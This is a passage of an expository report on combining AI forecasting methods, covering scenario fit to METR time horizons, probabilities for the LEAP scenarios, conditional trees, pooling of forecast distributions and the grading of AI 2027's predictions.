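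Progress Stalls is the scenario that fits recent evidence least well. Its 2030 systems have a software horizon of four hours, but the best models of 2026 already exceed that several times over, and the abilities of existing models don't normally disappear. Mathematics results also count against it. The OECD reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts.

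A defender could fall back on a variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which systems get better at coding and mathematics but not much else. METR's software horizons can't refute this variant, and they don't measure robotics or social skills. But METR also found that models had improved over a year at designing AI evaluations, a messier task that is hard to score. This is some evidence against the variant.

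The published level for Progress Slows now looks too low, but progress could still slow in the way the scenario assumes. The scenario's 50% horizon for mid-2030 is about 57 hours, which models would pass around March 2027 at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. Restarting the slowdown from 27 hours, with a first doubling of seven months and each later one 30% longer, gives about 430 hours by mid-2030. That is closer to the 585 hours the OECD published for Progress Continues than to its figure for Progress Slows. A planner who still considers a slowdown likely should therefore prepare for AI systems much more capable than those the scenario originally described.

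The Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates scenarios fit the measurements best, though both started too low. The data don't yet favour acceleration as the OECD defines it, which requires doubling times to keep shrinking for years and abilities to reach human level in areas that METR doesn't test. A single jump to a faster but steady rate would explain the 2026 results about as well.

### Why nobody can score the range yet

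The range is for 2030, so it has not been proved wrong. The OECD allows for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau, so capabilities could still be disappointing in 2030 even if progress is rapid in 2026. But rapid progress in 2026 can rule out the range's original lower bound, at least for software and mathematics, where a plateau would now begin at a much higher level.

Even in 2030, a score would mean little, because the range has no stated probability and covers almost every outcome. Someone could still check which scenario came closest, but assigning the nine indicator levels takes judgement, and several variants differ from their parent scenario by a single point on one indicator. The time horizons may not identify the closest scenario either, because the OECD considers them a poor guide to ability beyond one month, which it counts as 43,830 minutes. At the current doubling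 time, the best models would pass that in spring 2028.

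## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

A second way to combine the methods is to write the scenarios first, as the OECD did, and then ask forecasters how likely each one is. A planner can then see which futures deserve the most preparation, as long as the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Forecasters can also easily mistake a convincing story for a likely one.

### Why detailed stories feel likely

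A scenario can't be more likely than its least likely claim. If it contains five claims, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). With ten such claims, the chance is 11%. But detail often makes a scenario more convincing, because it explains how the outcome would come about.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they describe a test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where most of their 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone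 and 0.47% for both events, although the combination can't happen without the suspension.

Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. A minister who reads a single scenario about an AI take-off likewise has no simpler version to compare it with.

Philip Tetlock found a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants judged the chances of a few broad outcomes, such as Canada staying together or breaking apart, and worked through more specific scenarios that could lead to each. This could push the total of their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes well above 100%. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they could imagine how each scenario might come true, and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

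Suppose someone gives four mutually exclusive scenarios a 40% chance each, or 160% in total. Dividing each by 1.6 gives 25%, but this assumes that the exercise inflated all four estimates equally, when it probably inflated the estimate for the most vivid scenario the most. It is safer to ask for all the probabilities together, including one for "none of these".

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

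The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked about three scenarios together in its first survey, in summer 2025. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses them that way. An ability counts only if the system is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
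| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast, incremental advances with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes, with occasional help | Do so as fast as most people in any US home | Do chores in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters expected 14% to choose rapid progress, and the public expected 26%. This was one of the few questions on which the public expected more progress than the experts did.

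Bouchard (2025) objects in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario contains a great deal of progress. People who expect AI to stall can't choose anything slower, and undecided people may assume that the slow scenario is the least progress they should expect. Bouchard's best example is the household robot. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable, general one until mid-2032, although that is a higher standard than a robot that sometimes needs help.

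Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, argued in a reply below Bouchard's post that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring and the answers worse. Murphy noted that such replies are not official positions of the Forecasting Research Institute. Other LEAP questions cover a wider range, and on one of them experts gave a 16% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be no greater than that of the VCR. Some panellists thought that the slow scenario had already arrived.

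Murphy is right that everyone could give an answer, but the 28% for slow progress covers both a complete stall and steady progress just short of moderate, and a planner would prepare for those differently. We can't tell from the published answers whether the list influenced people, because everyone chose between the same three scenarios. Showing half the respondents a fourth option, "little progress since 2025", would have been a simple check.

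Events since then have weakened the objection for software and mathematics. In a comment on a later post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030 well below one in 1,000. By November 2026, models had 27-hour time horizons on METR's tasks, and OpenAI had disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof. The scenario's robotics abilities are still in doubt. A forecaster who expects fast progress in software but slow progress in robotics has no good option, because each scenario sets a single pace for both.

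### Vote shares and probabilities

The first version of the LEAP report wrongly described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The figure is a predicted share of votes, as titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so 36% is the expert's best answer. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% must think rapid progress has about a 4% chance.

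Many respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress anyway, and one superforecaster admitted to doing so. Since nobody knows how many did, the 23% can't be converted into a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report in response, but said the error did not greatly affect its main findings. It defended the question on the grounds that forecasts of a future vote can be scored, while people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal recommends asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote, so that the vote forecast can still be scored.

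A later survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), avoided the problem. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and used the same three scenarios, but asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
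| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These numbers are not very stable either. LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original. Karger and colleagues suggest that the later date or the different mix of respondents could explain the gap. Planners would therefore do better to treat these experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress as a range from 10% to 25% than as a precise figure.

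### Breaking scenarios into questions

Nobody can score these forecasts until the end of 2030. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose getting feedback sooner by writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. Each question needs a clear answer within a year or two, and the answer should be more likely in some scenarios than in others. *Future Indices* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, develops a similar method. Analysts break a broad question about the future into measurable quantities, ask a crowd to forecast them, and combine the forecasts into an index.

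The table below applies the idea to the three LEAP scenarios. Each percentage is invented and gives the chance of a "yes" by the end of 2027 if the world is heading for that scenario.

| Question | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has METR reported a 50% time horizon above 200 hours? | 20% | 50% | 90% | Yes |
| Can people buy a robot that loads a dishwasher without help? | 10% | 30% | 60% | No |
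| Do a leading company's agents complete 80% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks? | 30% | 60% | 90% | Yes |

Suppose a forecaster starts from the economists' probabilities, rounded to 39%, 47% and 14%. Multiplying each by the chances of the three answers gives:

- Slow: 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.021
- Moderate: 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.099
- Rapid: 0.14 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.045

Dividing each result by the total of all three gives new probabilities of 13% for the slow scenario, 60% for the middle one and 27% for rapid progress. The probability of rapid progress has nearly doubled, even though the robot has not appeared. The slow scenario has lost about two thirds of its probability, with the loss going almost evenly to the other two.

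The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario, which is doubtful here because better agents would probably produce both "yes" answers. If the research question adds nothing once the time horizon is known, the forecaster should leave it out, and the probability of rapid progress then rises only to 18%. Clusters should therefore include questions about different things, such as robots, costs and chip supply, even if software benchmarks are easier to find.

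Forecasters can update the scenario probabilities before the answers arrive. The starting probabilities imply a 44% chance that METR will report a horizon above 200 hours. If people with good records on short-range questions put it at 70%, and the forecaster trusts them, the probability of rapid progress rises from 14% to 21% and that of slow progress falls from 39% to 29%. This uses short-range skill, which can be tested, to help answer a long-range question. The link between the two still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the numbers in the table.

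### Conditional forecasts and trees

Every percentage in that table is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event assuming that another happens. METR (2025) collected real conditional forecasts in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

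The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Learning that AI could do such projects would therefore resolve most of their disagreement about acceleration. Better-than-human scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would do very little to resolve it, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. There were so few participants that the exact medians could easily have been different.

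Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with unconditional ones. The superforecasters' median chance of acceleration was 8% overall and 18% given the month-long ability. If one person held both forecasts, they could give the ability at most a 44% chance (8/18), because a higher chance would push the overall chance of acceleration above 8%. If they gave the ability a 30% chance, the chance of acceleration without it would be (8 − 0.3 × 18)/0.7, or about 3.7%.

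A conditional tree extends this to a series of questions. The first question splits into a "yes" and a "no" branch, and each branch leads to another question. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and the probabilities of all the paths add up to 100%. This helps forecasters avoid the conjunction fallacy, because they see the alternative at every step and not only the version that makes a good story. But ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths, so the tree has to include only questions whose answers would really change the forecast.

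For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers might change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which show how much they expected the answers to change their minds. By this measure, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. It may be decades before anyone knows whether the superforecasters would have been right to change their minds.

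Forecasters can also use scenario probabilities to combine conditional forecasts into an overall one. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected annual US growth up to 2030 to average 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the economists' scenario probabilities, these forecasts average 2.5%, which matches their direct forecast. Individual answers were less consistent. For up to 16% of economists and 42% of the public, depending on the question, the range of the overall forecast was too narrow to be consistent with their own forecast for the rapid scenario, though the curves fitted to their answers may explain some of these cases.

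In this example, the scenario probabilities have little effect on expected growth. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 40%, and reducing the other two in proportion, increases expected growth only from 2.5% to 2.7%. The economists disagreed far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about which level to expect. A finance ministry would therefore gain more from studying how firms adopt AI than from better estimating the probability of rapid progress.

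### Conditional probabilities and causes

Officials usually want to know what would happen if they did something, and they can't learn that from a conditional forecast. In Alexander's example, the economy may be more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election because a bad economy helped them win, even if their policies do no harm.

The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an alarming year, in which AI systems cause several near-disasters, and a 70% chance of a calm one. A strict safety law passes in 80% of alarming years and 20% of calm ones. The law cuts the risk of a serious accident by a third in both kinds of year, from 15% to 10% in an alarming year and from 1.5% to 1% in a calm one.

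The chance of an accident is 6.7% if the law passes, because the year was probably alarming, and 2.8% if it doesn't, because the year was probably calm. An accurate conditional forecast would therefore make the law look dangerous. Forecasters can avoid this by asking separately about alarming and calm years, where the law's benefit is visible. This works only if they have thought of everything that affects both the law and the accidents.

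The gaps between the economists' scenarios also need careful interpretation. The economists expected 55.0% of US adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and 59.2% if it was slow. Karger and colleagues roughly estimate from this difference that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs, but they warn that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways too. A country with rapid progress might also have more investment or different immigration policies.

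### AI forecasters and conditional questions

AI systems could make large trees of conditional questions practical, because they can answer a thousand related questions cheaply. Several forecasting companies already offer conditional forecasts. But according to Alexander, the AI systems that did badly in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test of such questions seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was.

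The experts whom Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within months.

Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can observe both what happened after a law passed and what would have happened without it. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure the change's effect. They can check whether an AI system's causal forecasts match that effect or just repeat the system's conditional forecasts. Meanwhile, anyone who uses an AI system to fill in a conditional tree can at least ask it separately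 for the overall probability and check that the branches add up to the same number.

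## Pooling several forecasts into one range

The third way to combine the methods is to merge several probability distributions into one, which forecasters call pooling. It suits a planner who needs one range but has several forecasts for the same quantity and date, such as a trend extrapolation, an expert panel's forecast and perhaps a few models. Forecasters can also pool scenarios once they have assigned them probabilities. For example, weighting the economists' growth forecasts by the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress was a simple kind of pooling.

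When forecasts disagree, the pooled range can cover most of what they predict or be about as narrow as one forecast's range, depending on the formula used to pool them.

### Linear, quantile and logarithmic pools

In the formulas below, Fᵢ(x) is the probability that forecast i gives to an outcome of x or less, fᵢ(x) is its probability density, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

| Method | Formula |
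|---|---|
| Linear pool | F(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x) |
| Quantile averaging | F⁻¹(u) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(u), for every probability u |
| Logarithmic pool | f(x) = (1/K) × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × …, where K makes the total probability 1 |

The linear pool averages probabilities. If one forecast gives a 60% chance that the time horizon will be 100 hours or less and another gives a 10% chance, an equally weighted pool gives 35%. AI Impacts used this method when it averaged its survey respondents' curves.

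Quantile averaging takes the value each forecast gives at the same probability and averages those values. For example, the pooled median is the average of the individual medians, and the pooled 90% point is the average of the individual 90% points. High and low forecasts therefore offset each other.

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities, so an outcome gets substantial probability only if every forecast gives it some. If even one forecast gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. For a yes-or-no event, the method is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. If two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool about 9%.

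*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a paper on epidemic forecasting, describes the assumptions behind the first two methods. The linear pool treats the forecasts as alternative futures, so it keeps their disagreement as part of the uncertainty. Quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of a single distribution, so it removes their disagreement as sampling error.

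### The variance of a linear pool

Drawing an outcome from a linear pool is like picking forecast i with probability wᵢ and then drawing an outcome from that forecast. If forecast i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the mean of the pool is μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ. The average squared outcome is σᵢ² + μᵢ² for forecast i, and therefore Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) for the pool. Subtracting μ² gives the pool's variance:

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

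If forecasts are pooled by averaging their probabilities, the pool's variance is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their means, so the pool gets wider as the means move further apart. Averaging the quantiles instead gives the same mean but never a larger variance. For normal distributions, the resulting standard deviation is the average of the individual ones, however far apart the means are.

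The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel attributed about half of the variation in its members' forecasts to disagreement between them. A linear pool would include this disagreement in the combined range, while quantile averaging would leave it out and give a range about as narrow as a typical member's.

### Two forecasts of a time horizon

Projecting METR's 27-hour time horizon twelve months ahead gave 89 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 272 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time. For illustration, we treat each figure as the median of a normal distribution on a base-2 logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The table pools the two distributions with equal weights.

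| | Median | 80% range | Standard deviation, in doublings | Chance of 139 to 174 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower forecast | 89 hours | 57 to 139 hours | 0.5 | 7% |
| Faster forecast | 272 hours | 174 to 424 hours | 0.5 | 7% |
| Quantile average | 156 hours | 100 to 243 hours | 0.5 | 26% |
| Linear pool | 156 hours | 66 to 364 hours | 0.95 | 7% |

The medians are 1.61 doublings apart, so each is 0.805 from the midpoint. The variance between the means is 0.805², or about 0.65, and the variance within each forecast is 0.5², or 0.25. The linear pool's variance is their sum, 0.90, and nearly three quarters of it comes from disagreement between the forecasts.

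The two original ranges don't overlap, and the quantile average is centred in the gap between them. It gives a 26% chance to horizons between 139 and 174 hours, although they are unlikely under both forecasts. The linear pool has two peaks, one near each original median.

The logarithmic pool gives the same result as quantile averaging here, because the two forecasts have the same standard deviation. When the widths differ, it gives more weight to the narrower forecast. Howerton and colleagues use an example with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5. Quantile averaging gives a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5, while the logarithmic pool would give 116 and 6.3. The extra weight is sensible if the second forecaster knows more, but not if that forecaster is overconfident.

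The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale. Averaging the same two forecasts in hours instead of doublings gives a median of about 180 hours and an 80% range of 116 to 281. The other two methods give the same answer on either scale. Anyone who publishes an averaged range for an exponentially growing quantity should therefore state which scale they used.

### When the wider range is right

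If only one of the two growth rates is right, the outcome will come from that forecast's distribution. The quantile average's 80% range would then contain the outcome only 37% of the time, whichever forecast is right, while the linear pool's would contain it 80% of the time.

If both forecasts are instead noisy estimates of the same distribution, centred at 156 hours, the quantile average is correct and the linear pool's "80%" range would contain the outcome about 99% of the time. A planner using that range would spend too much preparing for extremes.

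Howerton and colleagues tested both situations by simulating an outbreak among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates. In one version, they also made different assumptions about whether people lose their immunity. The disease dies out after 500 to 1,000 cases if immunity lasts, but may persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 if it wears off. Quantile averaging put one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, in the gap between the two outcomes. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

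Immunity hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, because that week came before immunity could wear off. The models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes. That share rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, as it would be if their differences were random errors.

The time-horizon example is closer to the disagreement about immunity. One forecast assumes the recent acceleration will last, and the other assumes growth will return to its old rate. This is structural uncertainty, so the wider range is the better choice. But the dip in the middle is hard to defend, because growth could also settle at an intermediate rate. A doubling time of about 4.7 months would lead to 156 hours. Adding a third forecast with that median and the same standard deviation, and weighting all three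 equally, gives a range of 73 to 331 hours and doubles the chance of an outcome between 139 and 174 hours.

Forecasters can also use both methods in turn. If five analysts fit the same curve to slightly different selections of METR's data, their forecasts differ mostly because of noise, so it makes sense to average their quantiles. A linear pool can then combine that average with forecasts based on different assumptions about growth. Howerton and colleagues suggest this kind of two-step approach for forecasts that fall into groups.

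A linear pool can be too wide even when the forecasts in it are well calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) cites a proof that a linear pool of two different, well-calibrated forecasts is never itself well calibrated. Each forecast already has the right width for the information behind it, and pooling adds the disagreement between them. The extra width helps if the original ranges are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan give this as a reason linear pools work well in practice.

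The linear pool doesn't always do better on real forecasts, though. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compares the two methods on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Those forecasters were predicting familiar quantities with long records, so noise may account for more of their disagreement than it does for disagreement about the future of AI.

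### Choosing the weights

In a linear pool of rival models, the natural weight for each model is the probability that it is right. A forecaster who gives the 3.6-month doubling time a 70% chance and the seven-month one 30% gets an 80% range of 77 to 394 hours. Bayesian model averaging calculates such weights from how well each model fits past data. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, points out that this method assumes one of the models is true.

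Even with equal weights, the pooled range depends on which forecasts someone chose to include. Suppose the forecaster adds the faster-than-exponential curve, which gave about 390 hours after a year, to the original two. With equal weights and the same standard deviation, the pooled range becomes 74 to 490 hours. The upper end rises because the new forecast is higher. The lower end also rises because the slow forecast now has only a third of the weight, even though there is no new evidence about slow growth.

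Organisers can instead weight experts by their tested performance, as in Cooke's classical model. *Averaging quantiles*, a page from a TU Delft course on expert judgement, explains that the model uses these weights in a linear pool.

Another option is trimming, which leaves out the most extreme values before averaging. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of US COVID-19 projections, includes a linear pool that drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value. In the simulated outbreak, trimming improved the linear pool's score on 69% of outcomes when Howerton and colleagues added a model with an unrealistically high transmission rate. Trimming is riskier for AI forecasts used in safety planning, because the outlier may be the only forecast that assigns a substantial probability to a dangerous possibility. Before removing an extreme forecast, it helps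 to check whether it comes from an error or from a different view of AI.

### Shared errors

Averaging makes a central forecast more accurate because some errors cancel. If n forecasts each have an error variance of σ², and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ, the variance of their summed errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

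With more forecasts, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.6, even an unlimited number of forecasts can't remove more than 40% of the error variance.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) expresses the same problem as an equivalent number of independent sources. For n forecasts with the same pairwise correlation ρ, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

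| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts are worth | 10 forecasts are worth | 100 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

High correlations between experts are common. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports values of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure may be too low, because the formula needs the correlation between their errors, and forecasts can also agree because they are right.

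In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, experts agree more when the evidence they use is correlated and when they give each piece similar importance. Carelessness makes them agree less because it adds random mistakes, so varied answers do not always mean that the experts have different information.

AI forecasts share much of their evidence. Many trend extrapolations are based on METR's time horizons, the expert panel asks about them directly, and the OECD and the UK Government both used them when writing scenarios. All of these forecasts could be too high if METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are at ordinary work. If the forecasters all assume an outdated growth rate, their forecasts will all be too low.

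For example, a trend model, an expert panel and a set of scenarios might share an error with a standard deviation of one doubling, while each also has an independent error of half a doubling. The correlation between any two of their total errors is then 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Averaging all three reduces the standard deviation of the error only from 1.12 doublings to 1.04, because averaging shrinks only the independent errors.

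A linear pool doesn't solve this problem, because it widens only when its components disagree. Wang and colleagues note that a pool of overconfident experts may stay overconfident if they have similar views. In spring 2026, for example, the expert panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year matched the seven-month trend. The agreement between the two forecasts would have added no width to a pool, although both were probably too low.

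The best addition to a pool may therefore be a less accurate forecast that uses different evidence. For METR-based forecasts, that could be one based on companies' records of which jobs their agents complete. But using different evidence doesn't always make a forecast worth adding. If one forecast has errors twice as large as another's and their errors are independent, the best weights are 80% for the more accurate forecast and 20% for the other, which cuts the error variance by a fifth compared with using the more accurate forecast alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the less accurate forecast should get no weight.

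### Evidence from other fields

These ideal weights come from *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). In a 1963 comparison of two forecasting methods, one was better than the other, but a simple average of the two outperformed both. Bates and Granger asked whether a weighted average could do better still. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

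*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews the research that followed and has a bibliography of more than 200 items. Clemen found that combining forecasts usually improved accuracy, and that simple averages often did better than more elaborate methods. Wang and colleagues reach similar conclusions from later work. In a forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, published in 1982, a simple average beat the individual methods. In a much later competition, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data.

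Simple averages do well even though Bates and Granger's weights are better in theory. A common explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the errors and correlations from limited data, and mistakes in these estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the better weights improve it. This favours equal weights, or weights set by rough judgement, for long-range AI forecasts, because almost none of them can be checked against outcomes yet. But most of the early evidence concerns single-number forecasts. According to Wang and colleagues, variety among the forecasts tends to help a combined number but can harm a combined distribution by making it too wide.

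Research on energy technology may be the closest comparison to AI. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) studied six technologies with both expert forecasts and data on actual costs. They also produced forecasts with four statistical models, using only the data available at various past dates. In some models, costs fall with time, and in others they fall as companies install more of a technology. They compared every forecast with the actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecast date.

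The models forecast costs better than the experts overall. Their 5%–95% ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did.

But both methods expected too little progress. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by CMCC, a climate research centre linked to one of the study's authors. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies, social change and market forces transformed the energy sector in ways that neither method captured.

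The average of two forecasts that are both too high is also too high, though it is closer to the truth than the worse forecast. An average can be more accurate than both forecasts only if the truth lies between them. For most of these technologies, averaging the experts' and the models' medians would have improved on the experts' forecasts without correcting the shared error.

The researchers warn against concluding that models are always better. They studied only six technologies, all in related industries and all forecast for the same year. Something that reduced costs across the energy sector could have affected most of the results at once, so the six cases provide less evidence than six independent tests would.

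There is very little evidence directly comparing methods of forecasting AI. Gruetzemacher wrote in 2019 that nobody had assessed how accurately Delphi and other powerful judgement-based methods forecast technology. Some studies had found that statistical methods were more accurate and that computers and autonomous systems were the most predictable technologies, but other researchers expected simple extrapolation to mislead. Later comparisons of a few trend or expert forecasts with METR's measurements mostly involve one closely related set of numbers over about a year. A proper test would compare models, experts and a pool with weights fixed in advance on the same large set of questions, covering robotics, costs and adoption as well as software, and check how often each one's 80% ranges contained the outcome.

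## The AI Futures Project's combined forecast, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses all three methods to forecast when AI will automate AI research. It published a scenario in April 2025 and a mathematical model that December, and it adjusts the model's results using its own judgement. It revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026 and gave reasons each time, so we can compare each forecast range with the evidence from the next few months.

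### AI 2027 and its milestones

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems automate coding around the start of 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, four authors wrote the content. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises and on independent forecasts from FutureSearch, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The authors thought only the part up to about April 2027 came close to a robust prediction, because governments might take extreme measures after that.

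Most of the team expected slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author explains that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The co-author suggests treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

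The team's later forecasts use three milestones:

- An automated coder (AC) exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

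No company is likely to face the first two choices in that form, so forecasters have to infer the milestones from something they can measure. Much of the disagreement about the model is about how to do that.

### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.

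The 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these figures a worse indicator. The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming that the scenario's date for full coding automation is January 2027 (21 months after publication) and that the pace stays constant.

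| Way of scoring | Pace | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The same observations therefore support dates 11 months apart. Even a single metric's grade can depend on which forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

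By August 2026, the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Newer data had already raised it to about 75% in July. The team also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, which probably raised the estimate a little more, since SWE-bench had been one of the slow metrics. Some events in the scenario had not happened by then. China had not merged its AI projects, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the security level of the scenario's leading company.

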